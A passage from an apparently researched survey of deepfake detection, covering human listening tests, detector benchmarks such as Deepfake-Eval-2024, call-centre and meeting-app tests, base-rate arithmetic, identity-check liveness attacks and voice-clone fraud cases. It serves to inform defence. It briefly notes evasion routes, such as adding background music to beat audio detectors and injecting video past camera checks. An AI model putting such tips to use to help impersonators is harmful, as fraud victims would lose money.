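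Friends and relatives may notice more than fans do. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, researchers cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. The 47 participants who knew the voices found the clones less trustworthy than the recordings or about as trustworthy, whereas 47 strangers tended to rate the clones higher. This suggests that acquaintances hear flaws in the clones, but participants didn't have to decide whether a clip was genuine.

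In August 2026, the University of York announced a more direct test in *Sir Michael Caine lends his voice to AI deepfake research*. Ben Gibb-Reid at York and Jennifer Williams at the University of Southampton will play people genuine recordings of Caine and clips from his licensed ElevenLabs replica. They also plan to look for linguistic features that reveal a clone. The announcement contains no results.

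### Faces and mixed media

Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants. The preprint, *As good as chance*, gives these averages:

| Medium | Average accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62.1% | 38.2–83.2% |
| Video | 57.3% | 47.8–66.6% |
| Images | 53.2% | 42.1–64.6% |
| Text | 52.0% | 37.4–65.9% |
| All | 55.5% | 48.9–62.1% |

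The preprint's title is too strong for these figures. Every interval includes 50%, so the data are compatible with either guessing or modest skill. The audio average is based on only eight results.

*Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) covers only still pictures of faces. Across 36 studies and 13,197 participants, accuracy was 56.1%, low but above chance. People did better on real faces than on fake ones, which may partly reflect a habit of answering "real".

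Many face experiments use invented people, so they test whether a face looks real and provide little evidence about impersonation. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, tested how well 172 young adults could tell synthetic faces and voices from real ones. The synthetic faces were also invented people, while the voices were Lavan's clones and recordings. Participants beat chance on both tasks, but those who were good with faces were not reliably good with voices. Their confidence was related to their accuracy for faces but not for voices. Unlike Lavan's listeners, they had heard labelled examples and practised with feedback beforehand, which may be why they could tell the clones from the recordings.

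People's ability to recognise fake videos also varies with the generator. In the DF26 experiment, viewers recognised about half of the newest fakes but three-quarters of an older set.

### Training, warnings and a detector's advice

Labelled examples alone do little to help people recognise fake voices. Mai and colleagues played five labelled fakes to half of their participants, who then did only slightly better than the rest. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026), Yang, Jiang and colleagues gave 30 Mandarin speakers about 12 minutes of stories labelled "human" or "AI". Their judgements barely improved, but after this training their brain responses to the two kinds of speech differed from about 55 milliseconds into the signal. They may have needed longer training to make use of that difference.

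Feedback after each answer seems to help more. In Müller and Choong's game, accuracy was 67% in the first five rounds and 71% among people who had played more than 15, with no further gain after about 20. Some of that rise may come from weaker players giving up.

Training can also make people more inclined to judge faces fake without making them better at telling fake from real. Mai and colleagues describe an experiment in which examples and advice about typical flaws helped people recognise fake faces but also made them reject more real ones. In another experiment, neither warning people about the harm deepfakes do nor rewarding correct answers helped them detect fake videos.

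Showing people a detector's prediction has worked better. Mai and colleagues cite a video experiment in which people's results improved significantly when they could change their answers after seeing a model's prediction. The benefit depends on the detector being right, which is least likely when it wasn't trained on the generator's output.

People given help, such as feedback, AI support or software that exaggerates a fake's flaws, averaged 65.1% accuracy in the preprint by Diel's team. Stockner and colleagues found an average of 62.2% for faces. Both averages are higher than those for all experiments, but the averages being compared come from different groups of studies, so the gap only roughly estimates the benefit. Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025) reviewed the same field in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* and called the results of such methods mixed.

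Barrington and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions. Their listeners judged longer and unscripted clips more accurately. In a follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 56.7% for scripted clips and 76.7% for unscripted ones, but the unscripted clips tended to be longer, so the cause is uncertain. Listeners often mentioned background noise as a clue, but it had no measurable effect on accuracy. The best performers relied on the pace of speech more than the worst did, which is consistent with Baroudi's study, where listeners complained that clones keep too steady a pace.

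### A frightened relative on a poor line

Participants in most of these experiments knew that some clips were fake and had nothing to do but listen. Someone who gets a call from what sounds like their daughter, crying after a car accident, is thinking about the accident. People also tend to believe what they hear until something makes them suspicious, so they may never ask whether the voice is real.

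In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 16 short scam messages to 22 people, who correctly judged whether a message was AI or human only 37.5% of the time. The AI messages used two stock voices, and two hired speakers recorded the human ones. All four voices read the same scripts, which had "um" and "uh" written in. The low score may reflect those voices more than a general inability to tell AI speech from human speech. The laboratory test also did not require anyone to recognise a relative's voice.

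A bad connection removes some of the detail that might expose a clone and gives the listener an innocent explanation for anything odd. Clear speech doesn't show that a voice is real, either. The Acoustical Society of America (2026) reports that voice clones are easier to understand than human speech in noisy surroundings. The researchers, Patti Adank and Han Wang, found an advantage of up to 20%, according to the American Institute of Physics.

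*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) is the closest experiment to a real family emergency. It simulated scam calls among seven pairs of relatives or friends, in which the person called heard a cloned familiar voice, apparently from a trusted number. Participants found the combination highly persuasive, particularly for a family emergency. The study is too small to give a detection rate, and it can't separate the effect of the voice from that of the number. The only immediate defence participants saw was a family codeword that a scammer could not easily guess.

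## Detectors tested on fakes that circulated online

Researchers made most of the fakes in the tests described so far, so they knew which generator had produced each one. That information is usually missing for fakes that spread on social media. People also crop them, add captions or music and repost them, and each platform compresses them differently. Tests on these *circulating fakes* show how detectors handle the material that journalists and fact-checkers receive, but someone first has to work out which items are fake.

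### Deepfake-Eval-2024

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how detectors performed at the end of 2024 on fakes that had circulated online. The team collected its material through TrueMedia.org, a non-profit service that checked suspicious media. The service was at first mainly for journalists and fact-checkers, then opened to everyone in September 2024. Users uploaded files, pasted links or tagged the service's bot on X. The team also added posts that X's Community Notes had flagged as possibly manipulated.

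The collection held 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images after the team removed duplicates and any pictures or videos without a realistic face. The items came from 88 websites and contain 52 languages, although about 79% of the speech is English. Fakes make up 47% of the videos, 39% of the audio files and 61% of the images.

Seven people labelled the items, three with experience of AI-generated media and four research interns. They looked for the original source with reverse image searches or by searching for quotations, and checked whether fact-checkers such as Snopes or AFP had covered the item. They also looked for signs of AI, such as waxy skin, merged fingers or garbled writing in pictures. A picture without a reliable source needed at least three of these signs to count as fake. For videos, the labellers relied mainly on whether the lips matched the sound. They discarded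 any item they couldn't settle.

Speech was the hardest to label, because a clone can sound much like a human impressionist. When no source settled the question, the labellers called a recording fake only if something about it seemed wrong and at least two commercial audio detectors also classed it as fake. This rule favours detectors, because the labellers would mark a clone that fooled the commercial products as "unknown" and exclude it, so it could never count as a missed fake. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the audio part easier than it should be.

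### How accurate the analysts were

To check the labels, the team leader reviewed about a tenth of the items and disagreed with the original label on 6.6% of videos, 7.9% of audio files and 9% of images. Chandra and colleagues infer that human analysts are at least 90% accurate and that detectors should be able to match them.

But two analysts who agree can both be wrong. The analysts could also find the original broadcast of a speech, whereas a detector has only the file. The 90% figure is therefore a better guide to what an investigator with time and a search engine can do than to what software can detect from the sound or picture alone.

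Most disagreements were about whether an item could be judged real or fake. One person said "real" and the other "fake" for only 2.1% of videos, 0.6% of audio files and none of the images.

### Open-source and commercial results

The team tested nine open-source detectors, three for each medium, first as published and then after fine-tuning on 60% of the collection. The fine-tuned versions faced the remaining 40%. These are the results for six of them:

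| Detector | AUC on original test | AUC here, as published | AUC here, fine-tuned | Fakes missed, fine-tuned | False alarms, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST (audio) | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 | 24% | 12% |
| P3 (audio) | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 18% | 12% |
| GenConViT (video) | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 35% | 17% |
| FTCN (video) | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 39% | 30% |
| NPR (image) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 22% | 46% |
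| UFD (image) | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0% | 100% |

AASIST, the small network used as a baseline in ASVspoof 5, went from a perfect score on ASVspoof 2019 to slightly worse than guessing when tested on fakes that circulated online. As published, it missed 49% of the fakes and flagged 63% of the genuine speech, while P3 flagged all the clips, both fake and genuine.

Fine-tuning brought both audio detectors above 0.9, so most of their failure came from unfamiliar material, as it did for older speech fakes in the tests by Müller and colleagues. However, the fakes used for fine-tuning and testing came from the same year, largely through the same service, and probably from many of the same generators. The gain therefore shows how well a detector can do with labelled examples of current fakes, which is an easier task than detecting next year's. Fine-tuning also didn't help every design. UFD, which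 adds a single layer to the vision model CLIP, still classified every picture as fake.

Seven companies supplied 22 commercial models in their December 2024 versions, on condition that the results stayed anonymous. Each query cost money, so the team ran all the models on a sample and only the best two for each medium on everything. These are the results for the best model in each medium, with false alarms worked out from the published precision, the share of alarms that were correct:

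| Medium | Accuracy | AUC | Fakes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 89% | 0.93 | 16% | about 7% |
| Images | 82% | 0.90 | 29% | about 1% |
| Video | 78% | 0.79 | 23% | about 21% |

The image and video models have similar accuracy but would suit different users. When the image model flags an image as fake, it is nearly always right, but it misses more than a quarter of the fakes. The video model would be hard to use where fakes are rare. If ten of 1,000 videos were fake, it would catch about eight of them but also flag about 200 genuine videos.

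The commercial models were only slightly more accurate than the best fine-tuned open models on audio and video, where the open models reached 86% and 75% respectively. The gap was wider on images, at 82% for the commercial models and 69% for the open ones. Chandra and colleagues suggest that the companies' advantage comes mainly from their training data. The audio comparison is rough because the open detectors scored four-second segments rather than whole files.

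### Music, silence and partly fake scenes

Background music was the audio detectors' most worrying weakness. Even after fine-tuning, their accuracy was about 18% lower on clips with music, and the share of fakes they missed was about 26% higher. People who make fakes often add music, and anyone trying to evade a detector can add it in a few seconds. Other background noise lowered accuracy by about 8%, and non-English speech lowered it by about 7%.

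Silence lowered accuracy by 35%, but part of this drop comes from the test's design. The labels apply to whole files, so a silent four-second segment from a fake recording presumably counts as fake, although it contains no speech to judge. A detector in actual use could skip such segments.

Fine-tuning reduced some of the video detectors' weaknesses but not others. Two of the published detectors were about 21% less accurate on videos that appeared to come from diffusion models such as Sora, and fine-tuning narrowed the gap to 5%. On videos in which only some of the faces were fake, the gap was still 17% after fine-tuning, down from 31%. When the manipulation affected a body, an object or the setting instead of a face, the gap grew from 17% to 35%. More examples can teach a detector to recognize the traces of a new generator, but they can't help much if the detector crops out the altered part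 of the picture.

Many errors had no cause that a person could see or hear. For instance, only about a third of the audio errors involved music.

Speech detectors have improved since 2024, but they still miss many of the fakes that circulate online. Neural Defend's ARCAS 290M, the 2026 product that caught nearly every fake in ASVspoof 5, missed about a fifth of those in a collection from social media. The best commercial audio model of December 2024 did at least as well on another collection, but the two collections differ too much for a direct comparison.

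### Political fakes and the detector that always answers "fake"

*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial detectors in September 2025 on 232 images and 173 videos from the Political Deepfakes Incident Database, which collects suspected fakes about politics, mostly from the United States. Most of the tested items had appeared on X. The study also tested 15 academic and government detectors and ten general-purpose models that can interpret images, including GPT-5.

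Its definition of a fake is much broader than the one in Deepfake-Eval-2024 and includes memes, cartoons and photographs edited by hand. Ten hired annotators first judged each item by eye, without searching online. Specialists in political deepfakes then investigated the items the annotators disagreed on and any that at least one annotator had called real. For mixed cases, such as a genuine news report that shows a deepfake, the specialists based their label on what the item as a whole was meant to communicate. A detector built to find synthetic pixels can therefore judge the pixels correctly and still be marked wrong.

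Most of the items are fake, which makes accuracy misleading. One of the general models, LLaVA-v1.5-13B, labelled everything fake and scored 86.2% on images and 81.5% on videos. These scores imply 32 genuine images and 32 genuine videos, although the paper gives 18 and 27. None of the three commercial video detectors reached 81.5%. The most accurate academic image detector, F3Net, scored 89.4%, but it labelled as fake all 15 genuine images in which the team's software had found a face.

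The paper also reports a "false acceptance rate", which here means the share of fakes that a detector passed as genuine. Together with the accuracy, it reveals how many genuine items each commercial product flagged:

| Product | Fake images missed | Genuine images flagged | Fake videos missed | Genuine videos flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality Defender | 5.5% | 4 of 32 | not tested | not tested |
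| AI or Not | 12.0% | 1 of 32 | 17.0% | 19 of 32 |
| Hive | 18.5% | 1 of 32 | 66.0% | 3 of 32 |

On video, AI or Not flagged most of the genuine clips as fake, while Hive passed most of the fakes as genuine. Lin and colleagues describe Hive in one passage as prone to calling real videos fake, but their figures show the reverse.

The academic detectors had AUCs of at most 0.75 for images and 0.74 for video. The government detectors came from an American defence research programme that had already ended, and one classified every fake video as real. Blurring, rotating or recompressing the items made little difference to most detectors, probably because the platforms had already removed much of the fine detail.

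GPT-5 had the highest AUC in the study on both images (0.97) and video (0.85), although its developers didn't build it for this task. Lin and colleagues suggest that paid models of this kind benefit from regular updates and from looking things up online. A simpler possibility is that GPT-5 had already learned about some of these fakes, since most date from 2023 and 2024 and many drew news coverage. The commercial detectors may also have been trained on some of them. Good results on famous fakes are weak evidence that a detector would catch a new clone of a private person. Despite its high AUC, GPT-5 missed 37% of the fake videos when the team set the threshold at 50 out of 100.

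### Tests that imitate circulating fakes

Some recent tests rely mostly on fakes made for the purpose, though they sound as if they use circulating ones. For *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, Pirogov and Artemev (2025) generated more than 500,000 face-swapped images by running two programs, SimSwap and InSwapper, on three public collections of portraits. They then compressed some of the images and enhanced others to imitate everyday processing. Their test is known by the name of Sumsub, a company that checks people's identities online.

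Fewer than half of the detectors tested had an AUC above 0.6, and the worst had 0.5. SBI, which trains on blended genuine photographs instead of deepfakes, was relatively strong. These results are a poor guide to current software because the detectors date from 2019 to 2022, as Miyachi and Uys point out. Their own 2026 detector scored 3 to 13 AUC points higher than SBI on the same kinds of image. The newer detector Effort also did well on InSwapper's videos in the Celeb-DF++ tests, so these fakes contain traces that software can find.

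*VendorBench-100*, by contrast, has only 100 images. Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026), in *VendorBench-100*, chose 79 fakes and 21 genuine photographs by hand to be difficult, and tested 36 detectors on them. The fakes include nearly identical face swaps, frames from Sora and Veo videos, and real photographs with one small part altered by a phone's AI editor. For some of the fakes, nobody knows which program made them. Most of the images are no more than 256 pixels on the longer side, which destroys much of the fine detail that detectors use. These are some of the results:

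| Detector | Type | AUC | Fakes caught | Genuine images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | Commercial | 0.98 | 99% | 3 of 21 |
| Reality Defender | Commercial | 0.89 | 84% | 2 of 21 |
| TruthScan | Commercial | 0.92 | 35% | 0 of 21 |
| Hive | Commercial | 0.90 | 30% | 0 of 21 |
| DRCT | Open source | 0.87 | 35% | 2 of 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General model | 0.79 | 35% | 0 of 21 |
| GLM-5.2 | General model | 0.47 | 90% | 21 of 21 |

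TruthScan ranks fakes above genuine images slightly more reliably than Reality Defender does, but it caught fewer than half as many fakes at the 0.5 threshold that Deshmukh and colleagues applied to every detector. A customer who kept that threshold would get little benefit from the better ranking. GLM-5.2 had an accuracy of 71% even though it flagged every genuine photograph as fake. To avoid rewarding this, they rank detectors by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for a detector that labels every image the same way.

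The false-alarm rates are very uncertain because the test included only 21 genuine photographs. Three alarms out of 21 is 14%, but the true rate for similar photographs could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 36%. The choice of images also has a large effect. Hive missed 70% of the fakes here, compared with 18.5% of the political ones, and Reality Defender missed 16%, compared with 5.5%. Deshmukh and colleagues describe the collection as a stress test that can't measure accuracy in everyday use.

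### Many generators, and cases that stay unsettled

The benchmark that comes closest to combining the two kinds of evidence is the work of Microsoft, Northwestern University and WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights. Roca, Postiglione and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics*, describe its first version. Most of it consists of fakes made for testing, with a small number from each of a great many generators:

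- For audio, there are 250 clips from each of 40 generation methods, plus three altered copies of every clip, for a total of 40,000. One copy has electronic noise, one has everyday background sounds and one plays at a different speed. Where a generator had no official sample voice, the team cloned someone who had died, because the rules that protect research participants don't cover the dead.
- For images, there are about 250 from each of 43 generators, along with some designed to fool detectors.
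- For video, there are ten clips from each of 27 generators, with no sound.

The samples are deliberately small, to make it practical to add new generators, including those that work only through a website, and to leave too little material to train a detector on. Microsoft dates the latest update to spring 2026.

WITNESS contributed real cases from its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which passes suspicious recordings from journalists and fact-checkers around the world to forensic specialists. Each case is labelled likely manipulated, likely authentic or inconsistent. "Inconsistent" means that the specialists couldn't reach a conclusion, for example because the recording was too compressed or nobody had the right tools for the language. Deepfake-Eval-2024 and the political audit both discard such cases, so their scores leave out the cases where investigators most need help. Nobody can tell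 whether a detector's verdict on an inconclusive recording is right, but a detector that gives confident verdicts on most of these recordings deserves suspicion.

Roca and colleagues published no detector scores with the benchmark. They advise buyers not to use it to compare commercial products, since they cannot stop a company from training on it.

### Only the fakes that somebody suspected

Fakes that circulated online can present difficulties that laboratory tests may omit, such as music playing under a cloned voice or one altered face in a crowd. Using them also helps avoid a weakness of collections made for testing, where genuine and fake items may differ in ways unrelated to forgery. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* found that simple classifiers attached to general-purpose pre-trained models performed nearly as well as specialised detectors in three media. A detector may therefore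 score well on such a test without learning much about how fakes differ from genuine recordings. Collections of circulating media can also contain accidental differences, but at least the genuine items have been through the same platforms as the fakes.

The maker of a circulating fake may have used three seconds of the victim's speech or several hours, and the generator is usually unknown. None of these collections can therefore show whether clones made from little data are harder to detect than others. If a detector misses a group of circulating fakes, its developer also can't simply generate more of the same kind for training, as the DF26 team could with its fakes.

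Doubtful labels also limit how small an error rate a test can measure. If the analysts disagree outright about 2% of the videos in a test set, the test can't confirm that a detector has a false-alarm rate of 0.2%. To measure a rate that low, developers need many thousands of recordings whose origin they know for certain.

The largest weakness of these collections is how fakes enter them. Suppose 1,000 cloned recordings circulate, and people report the 300 that sound odd. A detector catches 90% of the reported recordings but only 50% of the rest. A benchmark made from the reports would give a detection rate of 90%, while the rate across all 1,000 recordings is 62%.

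The error could also go the other way. TrueMedia's users often submitted items they couldn't decide about, so the most obvious fakes may be missing as well, and what fools a person doesn't necessarily fool software. Selection also affects the genuine items, because someone had a reason to doubt each one. The 21% false-alarm rate for video may therefore be higher than a platform would see on ordinary uploads.

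All of these collections depend on recordings that somebody could save and send in. A phone call made with a cloned voice usually leaves no recording, and the person who answered may never suspect that the voice was fake.

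## Detection during phone calls, video calls and identity checks

A detector that works during a call has less information than one that receives a saved file. An ordinary phone line carries only frequencies from about 300 to 3,400 Hz, which removes much of the detail in which generators leave traces. The person who answers has to respond within seconds and can't replay a sentence. Singh and colleagues point out that most detectors are also designed for complete recordings, whereas speech in a call arrives a little at a time.

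A detector can score a call again every few seconds, but each new score is another chance to flag a genuine caller. If a detector scored each call six times, with a 1% chance of a false alarm each time and independent errors, it would flag nearly 6% of genuine callers at least once. In practice, errors on the same call tend to occur together because the voice, phone and line stay the same, so the figure would be between 1% and 6%.

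The rarity of fakes is a bigger obstacle than any of these.

### Why nearly all alarms would be false

Suppose a bank receives 1,000,000 calls, and 100 of the callers use a cloned voice. The bank's detector catches 95% of clones and wrongly flags 1% of genuine calls. It raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only 0.9% of its alarms are correct.

The alarm is still informative, since a flagged call is about 94 times as likely to be a clone as the average call. But the average call has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being one. In terms of odds:

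odds after an alarm = odds before × (share of clones caught ÷ share of genuine calls flagged)

Here that is (100 ÷ 999,900) × (95% ÷ 1%), or about 0.0095. The bank can improve the result by lowering the false-alarm rate or by starting with better odds. To get better odds, it could run the detector only on suspicious payment requests, such as an urgent transfer to a new account. Suppose 10,000 calls fit that description, including 80 of the 100 clones:

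| Calls screened | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| All 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 10,000 suspicious requests | 1% | 76 | 99 | 43% |
| 10,000 suspicious requests | 0.1% | 76 | 10 | 88% |

If each alarm takes three minutes to check, staff would spend about 505 hours on alarms if the bank screened every call at the 1% rate, and less than nine if it screened only the suspicious requests. But 20 clones would then go unscreened. Some of those callers may be preparing a later theft, for example by changing the phone number on an account, so the bank would have to count such changes as suspicious too.

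Deepfakes may be even rarer among videos on social media. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020) suggests that they may make up fewer than one in a million. If one video in a million were a deepfake, about one in 10,500 alarms from the detector in the example would be correct.

Software could also detect suspicious calls from what the caller says. *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (2026) describes StreamFraudNet, which uses the speech in a call, human or synthetic, to estimate the risk of a scam as the call goes on. The English test used scripted dialogues in synthetic speech, so it left out the interruptions and background noise of real calls. The system runs faster than real time on the hardware tested, which did not include phones. The paper recommends reviewing flagged calls rather than blocking them automatically, because some warnings will be false.

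### Tests over phone lines and meeting apps

*On Deepfake Voice Detection* (Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft, reports the most realistic test of phone detection. Eighty people played both honest customers and fraudsters in calls to a staged call centre, following scripts but improvising much of the conversation. For the fake voices, they chose from ten speech generators. Some fed the synthetic voice straight into the phone, and others played it through a loudspeaker. The calls produced 1,120 fake and 1,143 genuine segments, none of which the detectors had trained on.

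The team scored each segment after 2, 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 seconds of speech and averaged the results. With false alarms at 1%, the best overall detector, which uses the foundation model WavLM, caught 88.2% of the fakes fed into the phone and 76.3% of those played through a loudspeaker. A much smaller network, with 3.6 million parameters instead of 318 million, caught 89.4% of the fakes fed into the phone. Realistic training data made more difference than size, as the small network, trained partly on fakes that had gone through phone calls, beat the larger ones trained only on ordinary datasets.

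Delgado and colleagues also show that the EER can be misleading for a call centre choosing a detector. On ASVspoof 5, without the EnCodec recordings, one version of the WavLM detector had an EER of 4.4% and another had 3.8%. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, however, the version with the lower EER missed more fakes, 33.8% compared with 28.4%.

The detectors and the call recordings belong to Microsoft, so outsiders can't repeat the test. The test is also too small to measure the very low false-alarm rates a bank needs, since a 1% rate would mean only about eleven false alarms among the genuine segments.

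Meeting apps process speech more heavily than a phone line does. They suppress noise, cancel echoes, compress the sound, fill gaps left by lost data and adjust the volume, and their makers don't publish exactly how. Xue, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *RTCFake*, sent real and synthetic speech from one computer to another through seven services, including Zoom, WeChat and Telegram. They then trained the same detector, a speech foundation model with AASIST on top, on different collections. The EERs were:

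| Training data | Original files | After transmission |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 42.5% | 44.9% |
| CD-ADD, another public collection | 33.9% | 34.0% |
| RTCFake, original files | 5.4% | 13.8% |
| RTCFake, transmitted files | 9.6% | 8.4% |
| RTCFake, both | 6.1% | 8.6% |
| RTCFake, both, matched by phoneme | 4.8% | 6.8% |

Sending audio through calling apps more than doubled the error rate of the detector trained on RTCFake's original files, with error rates ranging from 6.8% on one service to 20.4% on another. It hardly affected the detectors trained on public collections, which were already failing on untransmitted audio, mainly because the speech was unfamiliar to them.

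The last row of the table is for a training method based on phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. Apps alter fine acoustic detail but have to keep the words intelligible, so the method averages the detector's internal features over each phoneme. It then penalises the squared difference between the averages for the original and transmitted copies of the same sentence. This pushes the detector to rely more on clues that remain after transmission.

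Neural codecs in calling apps may also make audio deepfakes harder to detect. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that neural codecs sharply reduce the accuracy of detectors that otherwise perform well.

The Podonos leaderboard gives some idea of how commercial products perform at the thresholds their makers chose, although its published results cover only studio-quality clips. In the October figures that Selvarajan and colleagues reproduce, Corsound AI flagged 1.0% of genuine speech as fake but missed 23.1% of the fakes. Reality Defender missed 3.6% of the fakes but flagged 53.7% of genuine speech, and it rejected every clip shorter than 1.5 seconds, about as long as many people take to answer a phone. Speed is seldom the obstacle, since most products processed a clip in well under a second.

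### How little research covers live scams

Such tests are rare. Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, sorted 438 papers on deepfake detection from 2017 to 2025 by the threat they addressed. Surveys, work on provenance, and methods not aimed at a particular threat made up 49 of them. The other 389 included 276 (71.0%) on face swaps and talking heads of public figures, 111 (28.5%) on audio that was nearly all prerecorded, one on intimate images made without consent, and one on fakes shared in private messages. None dealt with real-time scams against consumers. Raza concludes that researchers prepared for political videos that did little damage, and that this mismatch now limits protection more than the detectors' ability does.

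The count of zero may partly reflect how Raza found and sorted papers. Raza gave each paper one main category, using keyword rules applied mainly to titles and abstracts, without a separate check by hand. The real-time category covered only alerts within a second on streaming speech, combined with a check on who is speaking, so a paper on telephone speech could be counted as audio instead. Raza acknowledges that the search found few papers from security conferences, where much of the work on fraud appears. The count also excluded papers from 2026, such as the one by Xue and colleagues. Earlier work on live voice cloning includes *DF-Captcha* (2022) and *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023).

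None of this is likely to overturn the main pattern. Raza resolved doubtful cases against the public-figure category, which still came out far ahead. Work on public figures also protects private people when the generator is known and the file is clean, because a generator leaves the same traces whoever the victim is. But the detectors that did well on Celeb-DF++ and then failed on DF26 suggest that good performance doesn't carry over easily even from one kind of face video to another, let alone from video files to phone calls.

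### Voice login and liveness checks

Some banks let customers log in by voice. The customer first records a sample, which the bank stores as a speaker embedding. On later calls, the system computes a new embedding and accepts the caller if the two are similar enough. A good clone can pass this comparison, so the bank also needs a detector for synthetic speech.

Raza calls for more work on checking together whether a voice is real and whether it belongs to a particular person. A bank with years of calls from a customer could learn the habits of pitch and pace that clones copy poorly. But no public benchmark exists for this kind of comparison on live calls. Until one does, a voice match is better suited to routing a call or reading out a balance than to approving a large payment.

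Companies that open accounts online often ask for a photograph of an identity document and a short video of the applicant's face. A *liveness check* is meant to confirm that a living person is in front of the camera. Passive checks look for signs of a flat or artificial surface, such as the glare of a screen. Active checks require the applicant to do something, such as turn their head or follow a moving dot.

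An impersonator can defeat a camera-based identity check in two ways. In a *presentation attack*, the impersonator shows the camera a picture, a mask or a video on another screen. The camera also records traces of the object that carries the fake, such as the screen's pixel grid or edges. In an *injection attack*, software replaces the camera's output with a prepared or live video. The checking service receives this video as if it had come from the camera, with no traces of a screen to detect.

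Asking the applicant to turn their head stops a printed photograph but not necessarily a live face swap. StreamingSwap and PersonaLive both copy the movements of the person operating them, so the impersonator can turn their own head. To stop injection, the service also has to verify that the video comes from a physical camera and an unaltered app. This device security check can work even when the fake face is flawless. It is harder to do on a website on an ordinary computer, because the applicant controls the software between the camera and the browser.

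In the Microsoft test, fake speech was harder to detect when played through a loudspeaker than when injected, so testing a detector only on injected speech would overstate its performance. The 13 widely used benchmarks that Raza examined have no comparable figures for faces, because none covers live or streaming video.

### Four frauds and how the money came back

In the best-known case, a finance employee at the engineering company Arup approved transfers of $25 million in 2024 after a video call in which, according to Raza, every other participant was synthetic. Xue and colleagues mention a 2025 case in which an executive lost $499,000 to fraudsters after a Zoom meeting with an imitation of the chief executive.

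The largest of these frauds used no video. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), citing two people familiar with the matter, describes the theft of €95 million from Fideuram, Intesa Sanpaolo's private bank. Both banks declined to comment. In February 2026, Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive, Carlo Messina. According to Forbes Italia's *Fideuram, 95 milioni trasferiti dopo un falso messaggio del ceo Messina* (2026), the message asked for urgent transfers to save a deal abroad. A caller using the cloned voice of a senior partner at a well-known law firm then confirmed the instruction. Molesini had his finance department send the money, mainly to accounts in China and Hong Kong.

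Fideuram soon noticed irregularities in the transfers and alerted banks and authorities in several countries, which recovered about €53 million. About €36 million passed through a chain of accounts into cryptocurrency and is still missing. Reuters also mentions a 2025 case in which the businessman Massimo Moratti sent nearly €1 million abroad after hearing the cloned voice of an Italian minister. The authorities later recovered that money.

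Payment monitoring limited the damage at Fideuram, but only after the money had left. A voice detector on the chairman's phone might have flagged the lawyer's call, but not the WhatsApp message. Calling Messina on a number already in the company directory, or calling the law firm's switchboard, would have exposed both. Fraudsters can supply their own confirmation, as they did here, so an unsolicited second message or call proves nothing, even if it seems to come from a different person.

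Training staff to listen more carefully would probably have helped less. In Müller and Choong's listening game, players who rated themselves as computing experts were only about four percentage points more accurate than everyone else.

### What the FBI's figures count

Four large cases say little about how common such fraud is. For complaints made in 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted AI-related fraud separately for the first time. PPC Land's *AI linked fraud costs Americans 893 million FBI reports for 2025* gives the totals and the figure for calls that imitate a relative in trouble. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* has the figure for investment scams, and SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026) the one for business email fraud:

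| Complaints | Reported losses |
|---|---|
| All online crime, about 1,009,000 complaints | $20.9 billion |
| Complaints that mention AI, 22,364 in all | $893 million |
| AI-related investment scams | $632 million |
| AI-related business email fraud | over $30 million |
| "Distress" calls with a cloned voice | just over $5 million |

About 2% of complaints and 4% of losses involve AI. Older people lost $352 million of the $893 million, according to AARP, the American organisation for people over 50.

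These figures count complaints that mention AI, not clones confirmed by analysing a recording, and the AI may be a false profile picture, a forged document or a chatbot. The FBI warns that the total may be too low. Victims who never realised that a voice was synthetic would not mention AI, and many victims report nothing. The total may also include some complaints that mistake a skilled human mimic for AI.

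The small losses reported for distress calls fit poorly with Raza's statement that cloned-voice calls are the fastest-growing deepfake harm by reported loss. The FBI's breakdown is new, so there is no earlier year to compare it with, and investment scams account for about 71% of the AI-related losses. Raza is right that cases like the one at Fideuram can be counted as business email fraud, in statistics that may not show a cloned voice was used. The FBI figures also measure only money lost, so they miss families who were frightened but never paid, who may be the majority.

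### Asking the caller to do something difficult

Instead of listening passively, a defender can ask a suspicious caller to make a sound that live voice-cloning software handles badly. Humming a tune or clapping while speaking is easy for most people, but may fall outside what a generator learned from ordinary speech. *DF-Captcha* sets out how a call-screening app could do this:

1. The app chooses a challenge to suit the type of call, the quality of the line, the level of suspicion and the caller's surroundings. It plays the request as a recorded message.
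2. The caller performs the task, and the app records the response.
3. The app cuts out the second or so of sound, or the few video frames, that contain the performance.
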